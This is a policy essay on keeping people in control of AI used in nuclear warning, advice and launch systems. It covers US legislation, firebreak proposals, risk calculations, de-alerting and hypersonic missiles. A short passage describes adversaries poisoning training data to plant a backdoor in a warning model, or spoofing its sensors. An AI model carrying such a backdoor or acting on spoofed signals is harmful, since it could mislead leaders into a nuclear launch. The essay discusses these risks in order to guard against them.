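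Some states have endorsed wordings of different scope. The United States made the narrow statement with China two years after adopting the wide one with its allies. Pakistan's own statement covers only decisions on use, but Pakistan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the phrase about informing and executing. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the Blueprint too.

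In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. Russia has a point about the definition, since the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. The association also finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

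### What US law requires

Congress wrote a version of the principle into section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the working of the weapons, the checks that a message comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. Such an action could be a crew turning its keys.

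Section 1638 is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular use of AI. It is narrower than the executive branch's pledge because it does not mention the warning and advice that inform the president. That part of the American commitment rests on policy documents, which a later administration could rewrite without asking Congress.

Some members of Congress have wanted an outright ban on nuclear launches by autonomous AI. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed by the American Institute of Physics, had 25 co-sponsors from both parties in the 2023–2024 Congress. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

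Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, tried again in March 2026 with the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but not the nuclear ban. A summary from her office, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), says the decision to launch should stay with the commander in chief, "not machines". The ban is on execution, so a model could still recommend a launch. Depending on how lawyers read "execution", the ban might also prohibit some uses that supporters of the official view would welcome, such as an AI tool that checks whether a launch order is genuine.

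In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a broader bill. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), it would ban using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that senior defence leaders would also have to approve other high-consequence uses, including nuclear ones, and notify Congress.

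Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the 2027 defence bill to include her text from the start, and she took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill fits her account only loosely. It says the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including "prohibited uses", but does not list them.

The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to nine, with both Slotkin and Gillibrand against, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The House committee passed its own version by 44 to 12. None of the nuclear provisions the Center highlights in either bill concerns AI. The House bill would require a regular report to Congress on the nuclear arsenal and its command systems every four years instead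 of every two, according to the Center's *Summary* (2026) of that bill, while the Senate bill would keep it at every two.

Congress has told the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses, but the requirement may not cover those used for nuclear work. Under the 2026 defence act, officials must develop a standard assessment by June 2027 and apply it to all major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful tools may have fewer users than that, and a model built for a small nuclear planning staff could easily fall below the threshold.

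The 2027 bill had stalled in the Senate by the summer of 2026. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is from 23 July, when a motion to begin considering the bill was withdrawn.

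## The case for human control over warning and advice as well

Some pledges, such as the 2024 US-China statement, follow a narrow rule that people control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under a wide rule, like the one in the 2022 American, British and French paper, people also control the warning and advice that inform that decision.

People who favour a wide rule argue that leaders can only respond to the attack that their warning system reports. If software reports 200 missiles that do not exist, a president with seven minutes to decide has little chance of discovering the error. The president could then order a nuclear strike based on false information without breaking the narrow rule. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, call promises to keep humans in the loop "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also ensure that the whole system is very unlikely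 to cause a mistaken launch.

Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but thinks states understand the risk and could ban such launches fairly easily. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and that nobody in a crisis will have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, and that the danger comes from miscalculation, arms racing and machine speed. If that is right, the narrow rule mostly forbids something states are unlikely to do anyway.

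Richard Correll, the current commander of US Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A year earlier, General Cotton had mainly described what the command would do with AI. Correll's statement does not show that AI processes nuclear warnings, because the command has many other tasks.

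### How a false warning could reach the president

The first technical problem is a lack of data. Models can learn to detect launches from recordings of tests, but there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack from which they could learn to tell whether a launch is part of one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that there have been only a few nuclear crises to train on. They expect this to push developers towards large language models, which learn from general text.

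Developers can also generate synthetic training data. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, illustrates the risk with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. In the scenario, an American warning model trained on synthetic data has detected every test launch. It then reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles, and the operator has little time to check. A perfect test record would be weak evidence that the model is reliable in such a war, because test launches happen in peacetime and usually a few at a time.

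The same shortage makes testing hard. As a statistical rule of thumb, a model must pass about 3,000 tests without a mistake before anyone can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases. The tests must also resemble real use. Engineers can count false alarms over thousands of hours of peacetime data, but they can't gather that much data from a war between superpowers.

An adversary could also interfere through poisoning or spoofing. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns a false pattern. It can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular signal. Spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor or a finished model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a 2025 policy memo, warns that such attacks could distort early-warning analysis and spread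 unnoticed in large models. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake its own attack, because that could bring real retaliation, but it might want to hide a real one. A third party might want to fake an attack. According to Su and colleagues, experts from China and the United States have discussed cyber operations by outsiders hoping to provoke a war.

Operators may not be able to tell when any of this has happened, because a neural network usually gives them a score without reasons they can check. Saltini and Pan expect some operators to trust the score too much and others to ignore it when they should act on it. Human oversight has failed before with simpler machines. American Patriot air-defence batteries had human operators in the loop when they shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

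Errors can also pass from one system to the next. Suppose one model labels a piece of debris as a missile, a second combines that label with other intelligence, and a third picks responses. If the label arrives without its uncertainty, the later models treat a guess as a fact. The United States confirms an attack with both infrared satellites and radar, but this check would give less protection if one model interpreted both sets of data, because a single flaw could cause the same mistake in both. Shanahan adds that no simulation can capture how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis, so exercises might not reveal how errors spread between models.

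Some errors could occur before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, in which armed forces use AI to predict an adversary's imminent launch and to find targets whose destruction would prevent it. A wrong prediction could lead to a conventional strike on another state's nuclear forces. The narrow rule would not apply to that strike, because nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

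### One radar track under two rules

Suppose that during a crisis satellites detect a faint flash of heat, and 12 minutes later a radar in Alaska picks up a single object. Its speed and altitude fit a missile, but its shape could also fit a piece of an old rocket.

AI tools for this problem are in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the object's heat signature with those of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Suppose these tools together rate the object as 90% likely to be a missile.

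| Step | Narrow rule: people control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Wide rule: people also control the critical steps before and after it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a missile? | Software can decide alone | An analyst examines the radar and infrared data and can overrule the software |
| Is it an attack? | Software can set the confidence rating and alert the president | An officer sets the rating and considers the political situation |
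| What are the options? | Software can choose and rank them | Staff choose them, or check the software's choice |
| Should the US respond? | The president decides | The president decides |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Software can do it once the president has decided | People check the order and carry it out |

If the object is debris, the wide rule gives people three chances to notice before the president has to decide. The second chance may be the most valuable. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. An officer might doubt that a country would start a nuclear war with one missile, but a model trained on speed and shape would have no basis for that doubt.

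If the missile is real, the checks take time from the president's decision. On Blair's timeline the president has from minute 10 to minute 17 to decide, so an analyst who spent one minute checking a radar track from minute 12 would leave four minutes to decide using the result. Much of this delay exists already, since NORAD's staff check the sensor data before they pass on an assessment. War on the Rocks suggests that AI might add only incremental improvements to an already advanced system. If so, a wide rule would mostly preserve what the United States does now and give up little.

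In this example, the wide rule adds a minute of delay and no protection if the analyst accepts the 90% figure without looking at the data. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that such deference can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who only watches the machine decide.

The other weakness is that the analyst does not see every track. Software meant to reduce false tracks will discard some objects, and a person who reviews only the rest cannot catch a real missile that was discarded. The rule would therefore have to require people to check a sample of the discarded objects. A missed missile would not by itself cause a mistaken launch, but Su and colleagues warn that the fear of missing an attack could drive states to automate more.

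### What the proposals would forbid or require

The simplest proposals put barriers in the command system. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls these barriers "firebreaks". As he described them at a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026, they would automatically block any step towards nuclear use or escalation until a person approved it. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI-assisted software could not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones once a nuclear war had begun.

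The first barrier would stop a faulty model from firing anything, but a false warning could still reach the president over the phone. The second would extend to the advice, and would probably rule out Peters's example of a commander asking a model which nuclear strike would be most likely to end the fighting. Many details are unsettled. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, calls earlier recommendations in this field "tentative and scattershot". The project plans to write a set of specific policy options, test them for the United States in tabletop exercises, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

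A separate warning channel checked by people would address false warnings more directly. The two-sensor principle could apply to software too, so that at least one route from a sensor to the warning officer used no trained model and was run by people who could read the data themselves. This would require more staff and regular practice, since analysts who rely on a model every day may lose the skill to work without it. A state would also have to keep some of its older processing, however well the new model scored.

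Other proposals would ban particular functions. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) advised states not to use AI for automated retaliation and judged fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems highly risky. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on such systems, which they think no state yet operates, although Russia is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. They say the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that its vehicle carried only conventional ones. These bans are easier to write than a rule on warning, but they don't cover warning systems.

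A slower approach is to assess each use of AI before adopting it. The Federation of American Scientists memo wants the Pentagon and the agency that looks after US warheads to agree on a standard assessment with three parts:

- Measure how often a model makes things up, using data close to what it would meet in service.
- Test it with real operators, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
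- Attack the model and its operators with known techniques, and watch how both behave.

The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would run the assessment. The memo would forbid nothing in advance, but it would apply stricter oversight to warning and decision support than to, for example, a model of how warheads age. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop sorted uses similarly. They worried more about uncheckable output meant for a rapid decision than about output that people could check without time pressure. Their distinction seems a better test than whether a system officially belongs to NC3, because it would also cover intelligence tools outside NC3.

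Saltini and Pan want a number. They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear weapons, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. An analyst would start with something that could go wrong, such as a model inventing threat data, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it:

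yearly risk = false warnings per year × chance that backup systems miss it × chance that operators miss it × chance that the leader acts on it

Suppose that a serious false warning occurs once in 10 years, backup systems fail to catch one in 1,000, operators fail to catch one in 100 of those, and the leader acts on one in 100 of the warnings that remain uncaught. The risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million a year, which is well under the limit. Now suppose that the operators see only the model's display and fail to catch half of the false warnings that reach them. The risk rises to one in two million a year, five times the limit, although the number of people in the loop has not changed.

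These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Saltini and Pan accept that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, so they would also keep layers of backup. They accept too that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. The calculation is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying that either is safe. Unlike a wide rule, this approach would allow a design with fewer human checks if the total risk stayed below the limit.

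Two further proposals concern openness. Shanahan wants US leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. A president would then at least know to ask about it. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, which Kimball quotes, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of command systems that contain AI. To put this principle into practice, a policy would have to list the steps that people control, which most current pledges do not do.

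### The dispute over definitions

Some of the disagreement is about which tasks the loop includes. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says the phrase "human in the loop" historically meant that people verified and analysed the warning data and dealt with technical problems, as well as making the launch decision. On that reading, the traditional rule already extends human control beyond the launch decision. But states have never said which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a decision. China and the United States also define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to the software used for command and control, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. A promise about "NC3" could therefore cover different things in each country.

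Most of the vocabulary comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the nuclear powers also disagree. Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. The United States mostly avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons.

Russia objects to the legally undefined term "meaningful human control". Su and colleagues report that Russia also considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", though the term could hardly be defined without such a discussion. Russia's officers do not seem to want machines in charge. The commander of its missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" and that the weapons needed constant human attention.

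Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They worry that praising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this worry led the United States to drop the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI while it was seeking other states' support for the declaration.

States could avoid much of this problem by naming the functions that AI may not perform. A rule that no AI system may select nuclear targets would require a definition of AI, which is hard to write, but not agreement on what makes control meaningful. For functions that stay partly automated, the talks on autonomous weapons offer a start. A 2024 UN report lists abilities that states think operators need, including enough information about the system, room for judgment and the power to interrupt it. A warning analyst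 would similarly need to see the underlying data and have the authority to overrule the software. The analyst would also need enough time to do so, which a definition cannot guarantee.

### What states could verify

Satellites can count missile silos but not software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors verified the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

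States could still show one another some things without giving away their war plans or the weak points of their sensors.

| What a state could show | What others would learn | What they still could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| A published list of the steps people control | What the state has committed itself to | Whether crews follow it in a crisis |
| Its testing standards and a summary of a safety review | How it looks for failures | Whether it tested the model it actually uses |
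| A launch centre with no data link from the warning computers | That this site had no link during the visit | Other sites, and changes made afterwards |
| Code, training data or logs, under strict confidentiality | How a model behaves in agreed tests | Whether the same model runs in the command post, and how it would behave in a real attack |

Nuclear-armed states have some precedent for sharing safety measures. Su and colleagues mention past cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. A state can explain how such a lock works in general without revealing the codes. Sharing a warning model would be harder, because an adversary who studied it could look for signals that fool it. Fujimoto and Benz propose agreements that protect secrets while letting inspectors examine parts of a system, but they describe this as a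 task for research. They also doubt that inspection would be enough, since nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic choice in use.

One proposal is to measure the computing power that armies devote to AI, which is easier to count. This might help with the largest models, but software that sorts radar tracks probably needs too little computing power for this method to detect.

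A former officer who worked in the Pentagon's command centre argues in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that arms control without verification is "theater". He wants agreements to cover observable behaviour, military deployment and forbidden missions, and dismisses the inspection of every line of code as a fantasy. The forbidden missions include an AI-directed strike on another state's nuclear command and warning systems. Other states could observe such a strike, though they might struggle to prove that AI had directed it. They could not observe a general using a model to rate an incoming attack. Kimball would rely on regular reports to a group of government experts, and in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) he also proposes independent audits. Auditors from the state's own government could examine secret systems, but a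 rival would have to trust their findings.

An unverifiable rule may still be worth having, because a state has its own reasons to follow it. Secretly removing the people who check its warnings would gain a state only a few minutes and make it more likely to start a war by mistake, so it has less reason to cheat than it would under a limit on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz think rivals might even insist that each other keep human control, since both fear the alternative. A state that expected to lose its forces or its leaders within minutes would be most tempted to cheat. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions.

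## The case for giving leaders more time

A state is most tempted to automate its response when it expects to lose its missiles or its leaders within minutes. Some arms control advocates would rather remove that expectation than regulate the software. They accept that flight times are fixed but argue that the deadline for firing back comes mostly from policy. On Blair's timeline, the president must decide by minute 17 because the United States wants to be able to fire its silo missiles before warheads start landing at minute 27. A state that does not plan to launch on warning can wait for proof of an attack, so it has less use for a machine that speeds up the decision.

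The argument for giving leaders more time is older than the debate about AI. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the Union of Concerned Scientists says that the United States and Russia keep hundreds of weapons on high alert, ready to launch within minutes, and that this has no appreciable security benefit. Kimball connected the two subjects in July 2026 when, alongside his firebreaks, he asked nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

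### One false warning, two policies

Suppose two states simultaneously receive a false satellite report that 200 missiles are rising from an adversary's silos. Both follow Blair's timeline. One must fire its silo missiles before impact, while the other relies on submarines at sea.

| Time since the reported launch | State that must fire before impact | State that relies on submarines |
|---|---|---|
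| Minute 4 | Staff rate the threat and call the leader | Staff rate the threat and call the leader |
| Minute 10 | The leader has seven minutes to decide | The leader can move to safety and alert successors |
| Minutes 10 to 15 | Radars find nothing, which contradicts the satellites | Radars find nothing, which contradicts the satellites |
| Minute 17 | Last moment to give the order | No decision is due |
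| Minute 27 | If the leader gave the order, the missiles are in flight and nobody can recall them | Nothing explodes, so the warning was probably false |
| Hours 1 to 24 | If the leader gave the order, a nuclear war has begun | Engineers look for the fault |

The first leader may well hold fire, as people have in every false alarm so far, but has to decide on contradictory evidence before a deadline. The second leader gains 10 minutes by waiting for impact and has much better evidence by then.

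If the attack were real, the second state would lose its silos. Its leader, or a successor, could then take hours to establish who had attacked, what had survived and how to respond. AI could help at less risk, because staff would have time to check its output. The leader and staff would have those hours only if the command network survived, which Blair doubted. They could rely on the extra time most when the warning was false, because no attack would have damaged the network.

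### How each measure would add time

Ending launch on warning means taking it out of war plans and no longer training for it. Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* describes a proposal by a commission of military experts led by James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commission called on the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning immediately and to take 20% of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and the rest within 10 years. Other nuclear-armed states would later agree not to put their weapons on high alert.

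A state can take missiles off alert, or de-alert them, through physical changes such as storing warheads away from the missiles, so that crews need hours or days to prepare a launch. This removes the seven-minute decision rather than lengthening it, because the state can no longer fire before impact in a surprise attack and its leader has no reason to hurry.

A no-first-use pledge could give an adversary's leader more time by making a warning of attack less believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any hour of a crisis there is a one in 10,000 chance of a real attack, which the sensors would certainly detect, and a one in 1,000 chance of a serious false alarm. A warning then has about a 9% chance of being real. If a pledge cut the chance of an attack to one in 100,000, the chance that a warning was real would fall to about 1%. This effect depends on the leader believing the pledge.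 China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". India also has a no-first-use policy, and told the UN in October 2026 that it was ready to turn it into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to Republic World's *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework at UN*.

A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first fits badly with launch on warning, because a state that fired in response to a false alarm would break it.

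Limits on fast missiles based near an adversary would give leaders more time by lengthening the shortest flight. If the fastest missile took 27 minutes to arrive instead of 15, the leader would have 12 more minutes. Lowther and McGiffin considered the opposite option, moving American missiles closer to adversaries. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles imposed such a limit on land-based launchers, but it ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew. Submarines are harder to limit because they can sail close to a coast, and revealing their locations would make them easier to destroy.

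Launch notifications help warning staff recognise a missile test or a space launch. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China told the United States, France and some other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile in September 2024. It did not tell Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to China. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement, asks its members to announce such launches in advance. In 2024 a UN committee voted 167 to one to support the code, with Iran against, the United Nations reported. Notifications cannot prevent a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983, when there was no launch to announce.

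### Silos and command centres

The main military objection to waiting is that it could encourage an attack. An adversary who expects the United States to launch on warning has little reason to aim at its silos, because they would be empty when the warheads arrived. If the United States promised to wait, a strike on the silos could destroy hundreds of missiles.

US officials also dispute that high alert is as dangerous as critics claim. Strategic Command rejects the phrase "hair trigger", and the government's 2002 nuclear review pointed to rigorous safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush had called keeping missiles on high alert an "unnecessary vestige of Cold War confrontation", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Barack Obama also promised change, but his administration's review left the missiles on alert, according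 to the group's *The Case for Ending Hair-Trigger Alert*.

In 2015, an American and a Russian general made the usual argument against launching on warning. They said both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike, so the threat of retaliation after an attack is enough to deter one (Common Dreams, 2015). Destroying the silos would gain an attacker little if the submarines could still fire. If US policy is already not to rely on launch on warning, as Chambers and colleagues say, the United States would also lose little by giving up the option.

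This reply is convincing as long as submarines stay hidden. If AI helps find them, as McGuire expects, the option to fire silo-based missiles early becomes more valuable.

Command centres are a harder problem, because submarines cannot replace a leader who dies before giving an order. Launch on warning does not solve this, because a missile from a nearby submarine could hit Washington just as the president's briefing ended. Sturdier communications and successors kept in separate places would help more.

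A state could also put more checks on its leader if there were no deadline. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* proposes taking missiles off alert, adopting a no-first-use or sole-purpose policy, and requiring another senior official to authorise a launch. This second authorisation would be easier to obtain without a seven-minute limit, but after an attack both officials, or their successors, would have to be alive and in contact.

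### A race back to alert

Critics of de-alerting also worry that when a crisis begins, each side might rush to put warheads back on its missiles, fearing that the other would finish first. Those preparations could look like the start of an attack, and a state that was ahead might be tempted to strike before its opponent caught up.

The two generals answered that countries with survivable forces have no need to re-alert, so no race would start. That is a good argument about what leaders ought to do, but they might still raise alert levels to show resolve. China plans to raise its alert status under a nuclear threat, "thereby deterring the enemy", according to its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues. Analysts describe six stages in China's process, starting with everyday readiness. In the next three, missile bases speed up their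 preparations, move to maximum readiness and give designated commanders authority to launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sets the timing, and the formal order authorises the launch.

Ending launch on warning without de-alerting would avoid a race to put missiles back on alert, because they would stay ready to launch. But other states would have only a promise to rely on.

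### Promises that outsiders cannot check

An adversary cannot check a president's intentions or read the secret war plans. No-first-use pledges are unverifiable for the same reason. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider first use if a defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule.

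De-alerting is easier to check because it leaves physical signs, and NTI wants the United States and Russia to agree on procedures for confirming it. Without inspections, even these signs can be ambiguous. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept that it could have happened unseen. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in early 2026, so the two countries would need a new agreement before inspectors could confirm de-alerting.

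A state might still benefit from a policy that others doubt, because its own leaders would have more time in a false alarm either way. Such doubts matter more for pledges of no first use, which are supposed to reassure the adversary.

### States with few survivable forces

The policy is hardest to defend for a state with a handful of missiles at known sites, because it could lose all of them by waiting.

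China long had a small arsenal and relied on concealment instead of speed. Kristensen and colleagues argue that because its launchers are dispersed in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power already cannot prevent all retaliation. They also think an attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give crews time to fit warheads to the missiles. Smaller countries have less room to hide launchers. They could build mobile missiles or submarines, though this means spending more on nuclear weapons and may alarm their neighbours.

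One UN resolution from 2025, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), urges the nuclear-weapon states to de-alert immediately and to stop improving their weapons. These two disarmament goals are in tension, because some states might need better-protected forces before they felt safe enough to de-alert. Kristensen and colleagues note that even China's nuclear expansion could have a calming effect, because leaders who worry less about losing their forces may be less likely to overreact.

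### Alert postures in 2026

The United States and Russia still have large numbers of silo missiles and the warning systems to launch them before incoming warheads hit. Both governments insist this is necessary and stabilising, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Britain's posture is much slower. All its warheads are for submarines, and its government has long said that the boat on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire.

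China's posture seems the most likely to change. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. China calls its peacetime alert level "moderate", but it has built about 350 new silos, and the Pentagon believes it wants an "early warning counterstrike", China's term for launching on warning.

The Pentagon said in its December 2025 report that China had "probably made progress" towards this in 2024, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The Washington Times (2025), citing the same report, said Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. That is close to the American pace on Blair's timeline. In December 2024 China also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession,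 which the Pentagon took as practice for a counterstrike. It considers the loaded silos "very likely intended" for such a counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Kristensen and colleagues are less sure. They write that the silos and satellites could equally help China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without firing on warning. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the account whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that President Xi Jinping, who has purged senior officers of the missile force, would normally hand warheads to the military.

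There is fairly strong evidence that China is building the ability to launch on warning, but much less that it has decided to adopt that policy. As long as its warheads are in storage, China could not launch on warning if it were attacked by surprise.

Since 1998, India has used its annual UN resolution "Reducing Nuclear Danger" to press states to keep their nuclear weapons less ready to launch. According to Republic World, the text warns of the danger of hair-trigger alert and asks states to de-alert their weapons quickly and stop aiming missiles at one another. Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. In 2025 the Assembly adopted India's text by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, after the United States, Britain and France requested a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).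 A broader disarmament resolution the same year, which asked states only to keep weapons at the "lowest possible alert levels", passed by 147 votes to five.

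## Do hypersonic missiles shorten the time to decide?

Between Russia and the United States, a hypersonic glide vehicle would arrive a few minutes before a ballistic missile on its usual arc, but after one on a depressed trajectory. Many officials and analysts believe the gap between hypersonic and older missiles is much larger, and Lowther and McGiffin use this belief to argue for automation. Detection is the better reason to worry, because radar on the ground sees a glider late and the defender cannot tell where it will land. The time a state loses as a result depends on its other sensors and on how close the launcher is.

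The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) calls the name "hypersonic" misleading, because ballistic missiles have flown faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 km/s) for more than half a century. The American Minuteman III reaches about Mach 23. Hypersonic gliders differ from ballistic missiles in that they fly lower and can change course in flight.

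### Where the claim comes from

RAND's press release *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), about a study of how these weapons might spread, says that they shorten the time a country under attack has to respond. Richard Speier, the study's lead author, said they would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy". The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) repeats RAND's estimate that ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead with a range of 3,000 km about 12 minutes before impact, but a glider only about six minutes before. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2020) also says that ground radar detects these weapons only late in their flight.

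In February 2019, senators asked General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, how long a Russian glider would take to hit the United States. He answered that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long or even less, depending on its design and where it was launched.

RAND's figures are for when radar first detects the missile and Hyten's are for when it lands, so RAND could be right about detection even if Hyten was wrong about the missile's speed.

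### A glider and a ballistic missile on the same rocket

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) is the most detailed public test of Hyten's claim. Tracy worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, and Wright at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They modelled the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same weight. They assumed both were launched on a Minotaur IV, the rocket used for the real HTV-2, so that any difference in arrival time would come from their flight paths.

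In the model, the rocket throws the glider above the atmosphere. The glider falls back into it, pulls up and begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch. At that point it is 3,100 km from the launch site, 49 km up and moving at 6.1 km/s. From there the model calculates, moment by moment, how gravity, lift and drag change the glider's speed, height and direction.

A glider takes a shorter route than a ballistic warhead that climbs more than 1,000 km into space, but it flies through air for most of the way. The lift that keeps it up also creates drag, and a glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km. Almost nothing slows the ballistic warhead in space, and on a depressed trajectory it also avoids most of the long climb.

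| Missile and path | Flight time | Left to decide, on Blair's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile from Russia, most energy-efficient arc | about 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Glider, western Russia to the eastern United States | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, depressed trajectory, 8,500 km, with a 500 kg warhead | about 21 minutes | 1 minute |

The last column subtracts the 20 minutes that Blair allowed for the other steps. A glider would leave the president five minutes to decide, two fewer than on Blair's timeline.

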